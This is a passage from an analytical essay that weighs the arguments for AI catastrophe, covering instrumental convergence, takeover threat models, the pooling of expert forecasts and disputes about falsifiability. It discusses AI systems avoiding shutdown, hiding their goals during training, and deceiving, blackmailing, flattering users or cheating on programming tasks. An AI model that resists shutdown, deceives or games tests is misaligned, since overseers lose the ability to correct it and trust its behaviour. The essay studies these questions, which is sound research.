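V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. The average covers all the sets of rewards the agent might have, weighted by how likely each is. Turner and colleagues proved that a situation with more options gives an agent at least as much power as one with fewer, under most ways of distributing the rewards. They inferred that most agents would avoid being shut down, since shutdown leaves no options.

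Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and can choose between being shut down and three other final states. If every ranking of the four states is equally likely, shutdown has a 25% chance of ranking first, so the agent has a 75% chance of avoiding it. With 99 other states, that chance rises to 99%.

Thorstad objects that this doesn't show what agents would do to avoid shutdown. Carlsmith's argument requires that agents disempower humanity, and an agent that prefers to keep running need not do that. Thorstad also imagines a region, Dreamland, where the agent can move freely between harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, but can never leave. If engineers add 96 such states to the original four, the same counting method implies that the agent will choose Dreamland 96% of the time. Either engineers have an easy way to make AI safe, or counting states is a poor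 way to predict what a real agent will want. Thorstad leans toward the second conclusion, since a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much the same.

The deeper problem is that training doesn't pick goals at random. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of possible value systems that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, argues that even an AI that wanted to keep its options open might have a reason not to disempower people, because it would then have fewer agents to interact with.

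Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, made related criticisms in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), before ChatGPT appeared. She distinguishes an agent that takes every effective opportunity to advance its goal from one that merely tends to bring it about. To keep a room at 68 degrees, a very ambitious thermostat might try to influence the culture or build a mining empire, while a simpler one just opens and closes the windows. Grace argues that customers would often prefer systems closer to the simpler thermostat, since ambitious ones would cause expensive surprises.

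Grace also doubts that a small error in an AI's values would be disastrous. According to an old argument, human values are fragile because leaving out one of them, such as a dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that a face without a nose also looks terrible, but AI systems trained on photographs learn the whole pattern, including the nose, and make smaller mistakes. She makes an exception for a system that develops different goals and hides them during training, because its values could be almost anything.

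In her 2022 essay, she could imagine an economy where most demand was for systems like GPT, which turned one piece of text into another without trying to achieve anything in the world. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the market has moved further towards goal-directed systems than that scenario suggested. Part of her argument still holds, because an agent that works on a task for a day need not want control of everything that could affect the task.

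### What survives the criticism

Thorstad's argument also has a gap. He attacks the claim that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power, but Carlsmith's premise is only that some misaligned systems would. If each of 100 differently trained systems had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 63%. This is a real weakness, but the 63% figure overstates it, because systems from the same few companies are likely to be safe or dangerous together, and one dangerous system among 99 safe ones might not gain much power.

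Defenders of the premise can also drop the claim about possible goals and rely on training. Christiano's 2019 account assumed that training itself favours influence-seeking, not that AI systems get their goals at random. Thorstad asks for this kind of specific assumption about training, and researchers can look for evidence of it by changing how they train systems and observing how the systems' behaviour changes.

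Whether the classic premises fit a system depends partly on how it learned its abilities. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that they fit language models badly, because models that learn by imitating human writing tend to pick up roughly human goals. But newer models are also trained with rewards for correct answers to problems a computer can check, whatever reasoning produces them. This resembles how earlier systems learned to play board games in strange, inhuman ways, and it could weaken the human-like habits that came from imitation.

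The same essay describes a danger that requires much less misalignment. People are fairly well aligned with one another, yet they still fight wars over scarce resources. AI systems with ordinary goals might compete with people in the same way, and each side's behaviour would depend on what it expected from the other. Most of Thorstad's criticisms do not apply to this threat model, because it does not require an agent that values power above everything else. It still requires systems that have their own interests and are strong enough to compete with humanity.

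The general thesis of instrumental convergence is therefore too weak to support the takeover models by itself. Power-seeking remains possible, and the better arguments for expecting it concern particular training methods. Those arguments can be tested, but they may not hold for a system trained differently.

### How capable is AI now?

Thorstad notes that one can resist Carlsmith's argument by denying that anyone will be able to build powerful enough systems by 2070. That position has become much harder to defend. By December 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them.

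These achievements do not show that AI outperforms people at most strategic tasks. A computer can check a proof within minutes, but it takes longer to judge whether a plan to win an election or hold an alliance together was good. AI systems may get less useful practice at such tasks, and researchers have less evidence of how well the systems do. Even so, planning a long research project involves some of the same skills, and a forecast that AI will stay weak at strategy for decades would now need a strong argument.

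The evidence for rapid progress also comes from tests that AI systems could have failed, such as finding a proof or writing a program that runs. All the threat models that rely on capable AI draw on this evidence, but sharing a well-supported premise makes their agreement count for only a little less.

However, capability is not specifically evidence of danger. Someone who expects people to align and oversee AI successfully can accept all these achievements, and may even expect AI to help.

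### A core and a point of failure

The shared premise about AI capability is now well supported, at least for the parts researchers can test. Both takeover models also depend on the doubtful premise that AI systems will seek power, so anyone who treats those models as separate confirmations is counting that premise twice. If it is false, the case for worrying about gradual disempowerment, dictatorship, engineered viruses and war is no weaker. But those four threat models are not evidence that AI systems will seek power, and they cannot support a forecast of AI takeover if that premise is false.

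The threat models may also share an assumption missing from the table, that defences will not keep up. AI that helps someone design a virus could also help others detect it and develop a vaccine. AI that replaces workers could also help citizens monitor their governments, and oversight tools could improve along with the systems they monitor. All six threat models depend on the danger growing faster than the response. The Sussex critics made a similar complaint about World3, whose modellers tried different limits but left out much of what people might do as they neared them. Adding a seventh threat model that made the same assumption would not test it.

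## Does disagreement about the mechanism count against the conclusion?

Suppose a shopkeeper recommends a watch because it is waterproof. When a customer points out that it isn't, he recommends it for its accuracy instead. The watch may well be accurate, but the customer has reason to suspect he would have recommended it even if it weren't. Some researchers have asked whether the growing list of AI threat models deserves the same suspicion.

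### Six arguments

Richard Ngo was new to the field when he attended a conference on advanced AI in 2019 and found that people's reasons for concern varied more than he had realised. Afterwards he distinguished six arguments in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). In his view, a person could accept any one of them without accepting the others:

- A superintelligent system would pursue its goal as hard as it could, and unless that goal matched human values, the system would seize control.
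- Even if people knew exactly what they wanted from such a system, nobody knows how to make it try to do that.
- Fairly ordinary AI systems will come to run the economy, and people will become unable to correct them when their values differ from ours.
- No human would use absolute power well for ever, so an AI that faithfully served one person could still ruin the future.
- People might use AI to cause a catastrophe, deliberately or by mistake.
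- AI will change the world so much that it is worth working out how to steer the change.

Ngo admitted that the arguments overlap and that most of them grew out of the first. They also support conclusions of different strengths. The last argument is a reason to pay attention to AI, and someone could accept it while rejecting the main conclusion.

More arguments usually make a claim more likely, but Ngo thought quality mattered much more than quantity, since weak arguments are easy to make up. He took the growing number of arguments as weak evidence against their quality. He wrote that when a field's reasons change but its conclusion doesn't, that is "a warning sign for motivated cognition", or reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants to hold.

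When a field replaces its main arguments, that seems to be weak evidence against its central claim. Suppose fields with a true central claim replace their main arguments 60% of the time, and fields with a false one do so 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.75, so someone who gave the claim a 20% probability should lower it to 16% after learning that the field has replaced its arguments.

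One commenter on Ngo's post saw little to worry about in people giving different reasons for the same conclusion. Several reasons can each be enough to support it, and different people will then naturally cite different ones. The suspicious case is a person who believes something for one reason, sees that reason fail, and then finds another. Another commenter suggested that a good outcome might require several things to go right, with each researcher working on whichever looked hardest.

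Ngo agreed that the evidence was weak, but he pointed to a change that didn't fit these explanations. Newer researchers tended to think an intelligence explosion was less likely, even though it was a key part of the first argument. The August 2020 survey later found a similar loss of confidence in the superintelligence scenario.

### How much change should a sound field show?

Ngo offered three explanations for the changes. Newcomers might have joined because of the old arguments, then rejected them and worked out new ones. Some of the founders might have changed their minds. Or people might have misread the founders, so that only the emphasis had changed. Ngo thought that either of the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Wei Dai, who had taken part in these debates since their early days, replied that even an important field would have some of both, so they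 would count against it only if there was more change than one would expect in an important field.

Invented figures can illustrate Dai's point. Suppose sound fields average two major changes of argument in a decade and unsound fields average four, with the changes coming at random. Two changes in a decade would then be evidence that a field is sound, with a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Three would be close to neutral, and four would be evidence that it is unsound, with a ratio of about 0.5. Ngo listed four changes, but nobody knows the real averages.

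Ngo answered that he had found more changes than he had expected, which made him slightly less confident. That is consistent with Dai's point, because how much Ngo's list should change someone's view depends on how many of the four changes they already knew about.

New evidence can also make an argument unnecessary. Another participant suggested that early writers relied on self-improvement because they couldn't see how people would build a dangerously capable system directly. Once AI began to succeed at one task after another, self-improvement no longer seemed essential. The change Ngo singled out has since partly reversed, and the arguments seem to have followed the evidence. AI has taken on a growing share of AI research, and Christiano has come to expect a rapid intelligence explosion.

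Dai has also defended long lists of dangers. He and Kokotajlo wrote *The Main Sources of AI Risk* to emphasise the many separate routes to a bad outcome, although they conceded that some entries are causes or subcategories of others. Ngo later proposed a useful test for such lists. He suspected that well-developed arguments made obscure ones look better than they were, so he asked whether Dai's arguments would still seem convincing if Yudkowsky were wrong about intelligence explosions and Christiano were wrong about influence-seeking systems. Dai said he had written many of his arguments for a world in which someone succeeded in building AI that tries to do what its users intend.

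### Did the conclusion stay the same?

The suspicion depends on the reasons having changed while the conclusion did not. Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the history in February 2019 and found that both had changed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had combined a focus on alignment, an assumption that AI would improve in a sudden jump, and the conclusion that existential catastrophe was a likely outcome. The argument relied heavily on the jump, which would allow one system to outgrow all its rivals and leave people no chance to fix misalignment by trial and error. The jump also explained how a system could hide its aims until it was too strong to stop.

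Christiano and Grace stopped assuming a sudden jump in AI capabilities but still based their arguments on the alignment problem. Other writers dropped the alignment problem too, and worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that gradually erodes human values. Adamczewski noted that these last dangers were rarely existential in scale, and that Christiano and Grace did not seem to take a position on whether the harms they described were existential. Some of the new arguments that seemed to support the old conclusion therefore supported a weaker one. People who revise their arguments honestly will often reach a weaker conclusion, but the change is hard to see if they keep the old wording.

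The group's membership had also changed. Some people were already worried about misuse in 2010 but were not part of the community whose reasons Adamczewski was tracing. When such people joined, the community's typical reasons would have changed even if nobody had changed their mind.

Adamczewski credited many of his ideas to a colleague, Ben Garfinkel, who had gone through the older arguments step by step. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview with him. Garfinkel disagreed with important steps in the arguments that people had worked out in detail. He had more sympathy for the newer arguments, but many of them consisted of only a few recent blog posts. He pointed out that people would be uneasy if the case for climate change rested on a few blog posts and one book that many of its readers had since moved away from.

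He compared his position to finding a doubtful assumption and some missing steps in a published proof. The theorem may still be true, and someone may be able to repair the proof, but until then nobody should treat the matter as settled.

Garfinkel's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from an AI accident fell roughly tenfold. He became more concerned about other dangers from AI, but not enough to offset the drop. He lost confidence in the arguments and then lowered his estimate, which is the opposite of what motivated reasoning would produce. One researcher's change of mind can't rule out motivated reasoning across the field, but it shows that checking the arguments could make an insider less worried. He still supported more work on AI safety. By then his concern about accidents rested mainly on a very general argument that AI systems already have safety problems, that future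 systems will be extremely powerful, and that the danger may grow with their power.

His complaint about thin sources is somewhat weaker now, because Carlsmith has since set out the case about power-seeking premise by premise, and Kulveit and colleagues have done the same for gradual disempowerment.

### The worries about nuclear weapons

Ngo also gave a reason not to take his own suspicion too far, and credited it to Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have worried that a government would use one deliberately, that one would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would spread much further than expected, or that the weapons would destabilise politics. A movement against nuclear weapons in the 1930s might have been as divided over its reasons as AI safety is now, but its general concern would still have been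 sound.

Dai used a similar comparison against Ngo's view that anyone proposing a new way for the world to end has to support it thoroughly. Dai imagined someone before the nuclear age who thought only one danger was argued well enough to take seriously, that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and who therefore took care to build only bombs that couldn't ignite it. Of the dangers on that person's list, this was the only one that turned out not to exist.

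These comparisons use a technology that turned out to be dangerous, but genetic engineering gives a different impression. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that moved genes between organisms, because they feared that engineered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance, produce toxins or carry genes from tumour viruses. Such work has since become routine and has caused no known epidemic, although the early precautions may have helped. Both technologies raised several different worries early on, so a variety of worries is weak evidence that a technology is dangerous rather than manageable.

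### Combining three experts' estimates

Suppose three experts each give a 30% probability to their favourite mechanism and 1% to each of the other two. If at most one of the mechanisms can occur, each expert's total probability of catastrophe is 30 + 1 + 1, or 32%. The experts agree exactly on that total, but each thinks the other two are almost certainly wrong about how a catastrophe would happen.

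The simplest way to combine their views is to average them. Each mechanism then gets (30 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 10.7%, and the total stays at 32%.

Another method is geometric pooling. For each possible outcome, it multiplies the three probabilities and takes the cube root, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

Each mechanism: cube root of (0.30 × 0.01 × 0.01) = 0.031

No catastrophe: cube root of (0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68) = 0.68

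Probability of catastrophe: (3 × 0.031) / (3 × 0.031 + 0.68) = 12%

If the three experts had estimated only the overall probability of catastrophe, each would have said 32%, and geometric pooling would have given 32% as well. It gives the lower figure only when the mechanisms count as separate outcomes.

The methods differ in how much weight they give an expert's dismissal. Averaging treats each expert as having a one-in-three chance of having the right picture, so one high figure for a mechanism keeps the group's figure well above zero, however low the other two are. Geometric pooling treats a very low figure as a sign that the expert knows something the others don't. If one expert gives a mechanism 0%, the group's figure is also 0%. The table shows how the result changes with the strength of the dismissals when each expert still gives 30% to a favourite mechanism.

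| Probability given to each rival mechanism | Every expert's headline figure | Average | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 40% | 31% |
| 1% | 32% | 32% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 2.8% |

Few people could say whether their probability for an unfamiliar scenario was 1% or 0.1%, but choosing one over the other changes the pooled figure by a factor of four.

Someone who trusted only the dismissals would take the lowest figure for each mechanism, 1%, and get a total of 3%, while someone who trusted only the endorsements would take the highest, 30%, and get 90%. The experts' agreement on 32% doesn't settle which of them is closer to the truth. That depends on whether the experts studied the rival mechanisms closely before dismissing them. Respondents to the August 2020 survey had little confidence in their answers, which is a reason not to let their low figures overrule other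 experts' higher ones.

The example also gives a test for the kind of reasoning Ngo worried about. Suppose new evidence rules out the first expert's mechanism. She had given 1% to each of the other two mechanisms and 68% to no catastrophe, so her total estimate of catastrophe should fall from 32% to 2/70, or about 2.9%. The other two experts' estimates should fall only from 32% to about 31%. If she still says 32% a year later, with 30% on a new mechanism, either she has learned something else or her confidence never depended on the mechanism she defended.

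### A verdict without a majority for any reason

Judges sometimes agree on a decision but disagree about the reasons for it. In *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949), the US Supreme Court considered a law that let residents of Washington, D.C., which is not a state, bring certain cases in federal court. Three justices upheld the law because they thought Congress had special powers over the District. Two upheld it because they thought the District counted as a state for this purpose. The other four rejected both arguments. The Court therefore upheld the law by five votes to four, although six justices rejected the first argument and seven rejected the second.

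Legal scholars call this kind of result a doctrinal paradox. If the justices had voted on each reason separately, they would have struck down the law. Averaging the experts' overall estimates is like voting on the verdict, while geometric pooling over mechanisms is closer to voting on the reasons.

A court needs a decision, and five votes provide one. Someone trying to work out how likely a catastrophe is has to consider how reliable the votes are. Suppose each of three mechanisms has an independent 10% chance of being a real danger, so that there is a 27% chance that at least one is. Three experts examine all three mechanisms, and each accepts a different one and rejects the rest. If an expert recognises a real danger 60% of the time and raises a false alarm 20% of the time, one acceptance and two rejections have a joint likelihood ratio of

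(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.75.

The chance that at least one danger is real falls from 27% to 21%, even though all three experts believe that one is.

If experts are more cautious, recognising a real danger only 40% of the time but raising a false alarm only 5% of the time, the ratio is 3.2 and the chance rises to 60%. One acceptance then outweighs two rejections, because these experts often miss real dangers but rarely raise false alarms. Both calculations assume that the experts err independently.

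Nobody has measured these rates for AI researchers. It is too early to know whether the events in most of the threat models will happen, so there is no record of false alarms to count.

### Evolution and continental drift

Scientists have often agreed that something happened while disagreeing about how. Within about twenty years of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), most biologists accepted that species descend from common ancestors, but many doubted that natural selection was the main cause. Around 1900, some thought that animals passed on characteristics acquired during their lives, others that species had an inner tendency to develop in a particular direction, and others that new species arose through large, sudden mutations. Natural selection won general acceptance only in the 1930s and 1940s, after geneticists had worked out mathematically how small inherited advantages spread.

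The dispute did little to weaken the case for common descent, because most of the evidence didn't depend on any of these mechanisms. A bat's wing, a whale's flipper and a human arm contain the same arrangement of bones. Species on remote islands resemble those on the nearest mainland. *Archaeopteryx*, a fossil found in Germany in the early 1860s, had feathers like a bird's, but its teeth and long bony tail were like a reptile's. A biologist could accept all this as evidence of shared ancestry without knowing what had made the species change.

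Continental drift met more resistance when the German scientist Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912. He argued that the continents had once formed a single landmass, and pointed to matching rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, including those of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile found only in South America and southern Africa. He suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides had moved the continents, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these were far too weak. Most geologists rejected drift for decades.

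Geologists rejected continental drift only partly because it lacked a mechanism. In the late 1920s Arthur Holmes proposed that slow currents of hot rock inside the Earth carried the continents along, which is much closer to the modern view, but few geologists changed their minds. The historian Naomi Oreskes has argued that the lack of a mechanism was not the main obstacle. Geologists had, after all, accepted ice ages long before they agreed on what caused them. Wegener's direct evidence was also open to question. Animals might have crossed the Atlantic on land bridges that later sank, and the measurements he cited had Greenland drifting many metres a year, which is hundreds of times too fast.

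Better direct evidence changed geologists' minds. Old rocks preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field from when they formed, and in the 1950s researchers found that rocks from different continents indicated different past positions for the magnetic pole, unless the continents had moved. In the 1960s researchers explained the matching magnetic stripes on either side of underwater ridges as new rock that had formed at the ridge and spread outwards. Sunken land bridges couldn't explain either finding. Most geologists accepted by the end of the decade that continents move, and they still debate how much each force contributes.

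Having several proposed mechanisms is no substitute for this kind of evidence. When two chemists announced in 1989 that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, several physicists, including the Nobel laureate Julian Schwinger, proposed theories of how it might work, but most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment found no fusion.

Common descent and continental drift concerned events that had already happened and left traces. An AI catastrophe would lie in the future, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere. A few considerations bear on the conclusion without relying on a detailed mechanism. One is Hinton's comparison of AI to a more intelligent species, which Ngo includes in his sixth argument. But humans are the only species whose intelligence has given it so much control, and people didn't design, train or test themselves as they do AI systems.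 The comparison is therefore a reason for caution but weak grounds for estimating a probability.

Disagreement about mechanisms should weaken the case for an AI catastrophe more than it weakened the case for evolution, because there is so little direct evidence for a catastrophe. How much more depends on what people disagree about. The mechanisms proposed for evolution in 1900 were rival explanations of the same facts, so evidence for one was usually evidence against the others. But if AI makes it easier to build a virus, that doesn't make an AI takeover less likely. Two researchers don't contradict each other just by studying different dangers, but they do if each has examined both dangers and thinks the one the other studies is impossible.

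### Predicting the outcome without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares think people can be confident about the outcome without knowing the mechanism. *Book Review*, a summary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes their principle that "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints". Their book includes a story about an AI that destroys humanity, but in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they explain that it isn't a prediction. Even if each choice in such a story is plausible, the whole story is very unlikely. But they argue that many other stories end the same way.

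Two everyday examples of predicting an outcome without predicting its details appear in Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* A person who buys a lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, though nobody can predict which numbers they will choose or which will come up. An ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, though nobody can trace its molecules. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses chess to make a slightly different point, that a surprising move from a stronger player teaches the weaker player something about the game. When Stockfish, a chess program, makes a move that looks like a mistake, the weaker player should conclude that the move is probably good.

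These examples show that such predictions are possible, but they require good evidence about the outcome that doesn't depend on the path, much like the evidence for common descent. In a lottery where players choose six numbers from 49, only one of the 13,983,816 equally likely combinations wins the jackpot. Physicists can explain why ice melts in hot water, and everyone has seen it happen. Stockfish has an enormous record of beating people at chess, and the rules of chess define what winning means.

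A superintelligence has no such record. Two chess players also can't both win, but Yudkowsky and Soares have to prove, as part of their case, that the same is true of humans and an AI. An AI might not want anything that conflicts with human survival, several AI systems might oppose one another, and an AI that gained most of the world's resources might still leave people alive. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The chess comparison helps only with the second.

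Suppose a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity 95% of the time. If the chance of such a conflict is 90%, humanity's chance of defeat is 85.5%, but if it is 10%, the chance of defeat is only 9.5%. Playing more chess against Stockfish could make someone more confident in the 95% figure, but it wouldn't help them judge how likely a conflict is.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also argues without committing to a path, but his conclusion is more modest. He rejects the claim that training will inevitably make powerful systems seek control. In his experience, clean theoretical stories about AI are often wrong. He also objects that this one assumes a system will pursue a single narrow goal, whereas AI models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text.

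He then defends a more moderate version, which he thinks doesn't depend on any specific story about how things go wrong. AI companies have already seen deception, blackmail and cheating in their models. Amodei argues that as systems become more capable, some of their strange behaviour will be coherent and persistent, and some of that will be destructive. As illustrations, he suggests that a system might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to eliminate everyone else.

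This argument needs less evidence because its conclusion is weaker. Amodei claims there is a real chance of misalignment, but denies that first principles show it to be inevitable or even probable. Experiments can also test his main premise, that AI developers can't reliably control what their models learn. But he doesn't estimate how much of the strange behaviour would become dangerous, so a reader who accepts every step could put the risk at 1% or at 20%.

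### Are these claims unfalsifiable?

The sharpest attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company whose long-term aim is to automate all valuable work. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that a theory can't be tested in practice if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems, and it compares the theory's method to theology. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training would make a system act friendly whatever its real goals.

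Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of an office worker who brings in homemade cookies. She could be planning to poison everyone, and a poisoner would act just as friendly, but without specific evidence the idea is absurd because people know a lot about office workers. If one in ten million were a poisoner, and poisoners were as likely to bring cookies as anyone else, the chance that she is a poisoner would still be one in ten million after she brought them. Friendly behaviour from an AI is just as uninformative if a dangerous system would act the same way, so the starting probability that the AI is dangerous needs its own defence. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on an analogy with evolution to defend theirs. Barnett and colleagues reject the analogy because training adjusts a network directly, whereas evolution can shape a brain only through genes.

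The two sides also disagree about the existing evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares list blackmail, cheating on programming tasks, extreme flattery and a chatbot's praise of Hitler among the signs that AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues call all of this recognisably human. Each side can fit the same behaviour to its own theory, so the behaviour gives little reason to prefer either one. Behaviour unlike anything humans do would be more informative, especially if it became more common as companies trained AI systems less through imitation and more through rewards.

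Someone could reply that humanlike drives are dangerous enough in a system with superhuman abilities. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay said that this would be a different argument from Yudkowsky and Soares's, and that people should evaluate it separately. It may well be a better argument, but anyone who adopts it and stays as confident as before is doing what Ngo warned about.

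Whether a theory is testable depends on which rival it is compared with. Yudkowsky and Soares have done well compared with people who thought highly capable AI was many decades away, but that success doesn't favour them over the founders of Mechanize, who also expect very capable AI. Both sides expect most systems to seem helpful most of the time for now, so everyday experience can't refute either side's view of superintelligence.

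They differ more clearly on whether developers can learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people will have only one try, because developers have to make every fix before a system is strong enough to win, and the fixes have to keep working afterwards. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some situations but not in others. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. They also point out that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept finding problems and patching them.

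Garfinkel suggested in 2020 that if progress was gradual and training often produced deceptive systems, some of them would try to deceive people and fail. If each attempt had a 90% chance of escaping notice, the chance that 50 independent attempts would all do so is about 0.5%. The attempts would not really be independent, since copies of one model might all hold back in the same circumstances, but the general prediction has held up. The deception and blackmail that Amodei describes are failures of this kind, since people noticed them. They make it harder to maintain either that training never produces such behaviour or that there would be no warning.

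If developers catch fewer cases of deception after a patch, that doesn't show whether the fix will last. The patch might have removed the deception, or it might have taught the system to deceive people only when they are unlikely to notice. To tell these apart, researchers would have to plant a hidden goal in a model, apply the usual patches, and check whether the goal was still there. Barnett and colleagues should expect patching to remove such goals even from the most capable models, while Yudkowsky and Soares should expect it to fail more often as models improve.

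## Could a shared outlook or shared sources explain the agreement?

Experiments on today's models can't fully settle what far more capable ones would do, so people also rely on judgement, which depends on their general outlook and on whom they have read and worked with. Either influence could lead many researchers to fear an AI catastrophe whether or not one is likely. As the earlier calculations showed, even a 10% chance of such a shared bias can remove most of the weight of their agreement.

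### Choosing the mood first

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people often choose a mood first and then look for views that match it, which he calls mood affiliation (*The fallacy of mood affiliation*, on his blog Marginal Revolution, 2011). In debates about economic growth, for example, optimists and pessimists each hold a set of opinions on questions that ought to be independent.

Cowen (2023) adds that thinking about AI would make people gloomy because destruction is easier than creation and makes a simpler story. Someone describing a future in which people live well alongside powerful AI has to explain how many changes in work, law and politics fit together, whereas a story about the end of the world needs only one thing to go wrong. Cowen concludes that the longer people think about the future from scratch, the more pessimistic they become.

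Together, the two ideas would explain why worried researchers agree on the conclusion but disagree on the mechanism. Anxious people would be more likely to study AI risk, and years of thinking about it would make them more anxious. Each would think of a different disaster, because many are imaginable. Refuting one threat model would then change few minds, which would fit Ngo's observation that the field kept its conclusion while its reasons changed.

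Cowen's colleague Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib in 2015 that this was incomplete, because some moods are signs of error and others are signs of accuracy. People rightly trust someone who discusses alleged war crimes sombrely more than someone who is flippant about them. Caplan would expect a reasonable person who thought fossil fuels were dangerous to feel sad about losing something so useful and grateful for what it had done. He finds activists less credible if they feel neither sadness nor gratitude, though they may still be right.

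Some prominent AI researchers pass this test. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the same techniques, told the BBC that he felt lost. But a sincere person who was mistaken would feel the same way, so while mood can help identify people who don't believe what they are saying, it is much less useful for telling which sincere people are right. The appropriate mood is also hard to determine. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that he would take someone less seriously if they told him calmly that his house was on fire.

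Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, answered Cowen's 2023 essay with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. Cowen had recommended "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely. Alexander imagined a starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that shouldn't reassure anyone. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which was killing everyone, and put the risk at 1%, but that figure would depend on how finely they had divided the peaceful possibilities. Past cases don't settle the probability either. No major invention has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero, but Alexander counts about a dozen times that a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%.

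This is a good answer to anyone who treats ignorance as a reason not to worry. It doesn't address Cowen's psychological claim that reflection makes people more pessimistic, which needs to be tested with data.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known data come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead) and experts in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. They estimated the risks to humanity, exchanged arguments and could earn money by persuading one another.

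According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

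Mood affiliation predicts the correlation between risks. If gloomy people worry about everything, their worry about AI is weaker evidence about AI itself. But at least four other things could produce the same correlation.

The risks may have a common cause. Someone who thinks governments are bad at cooperating in a crisis has a good reason to raise all three estimates. The risks also overlap, because AI could help someone create a virus, or it could make leaders quicker to launch missiles. A participant who expected AI to advance quickly should therefore have expected more biological and nuclear danger.

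Some of the correlation could come from how forecasters use small numbers. Suppose one forecaster never writes a figure below 1%, and another will write 0.01%. The first will look a hundred times more worried about every remote danger, even if both are equally worried. A survey of the public that accompanied the tournament suggests that such effects can be large. When the institute asked people for odds, such as 1 in a million, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute said he expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions, but nobody had measured it.

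The remaining possible explanation is how participants were recruited. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and effective altruism has long treated AI and engineered pandemics as priorities. If half of a sample came from a community where everyone put each risk at 10%, and the other half from one where everyone put each at 1%, estimates of the different risks would be perfectly correlated across the sample, even though nobody was more pessimistic than others in their own community. Experts were also more likely than superforecasters to drop out (51% against 19%), so those who finished may have been unusually interested in the subject.

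A later survey suggests that estimates depend a good deal on who is recruited. In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that their median was 5%. If rapid progress makes people more worried, the later figure should have been higher, because AI had advanced enormously in between. The simplest explanation is that the institute asked a different mix of people.

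The correlation is still useful for weighing individual forecasts. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk from AI at 10%. One also gives 10% each to nuclear war and engineered viruses, while the other gives 0.1% to each. The second forecaster's AI figure is better evidence about AI in particular, because neither general pessimism nor a habit of giving high estimates can explain it.

### Eight weeks of argument

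In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive approach. It had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking on video calls. The worried participants were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on AI safety and also funded this project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

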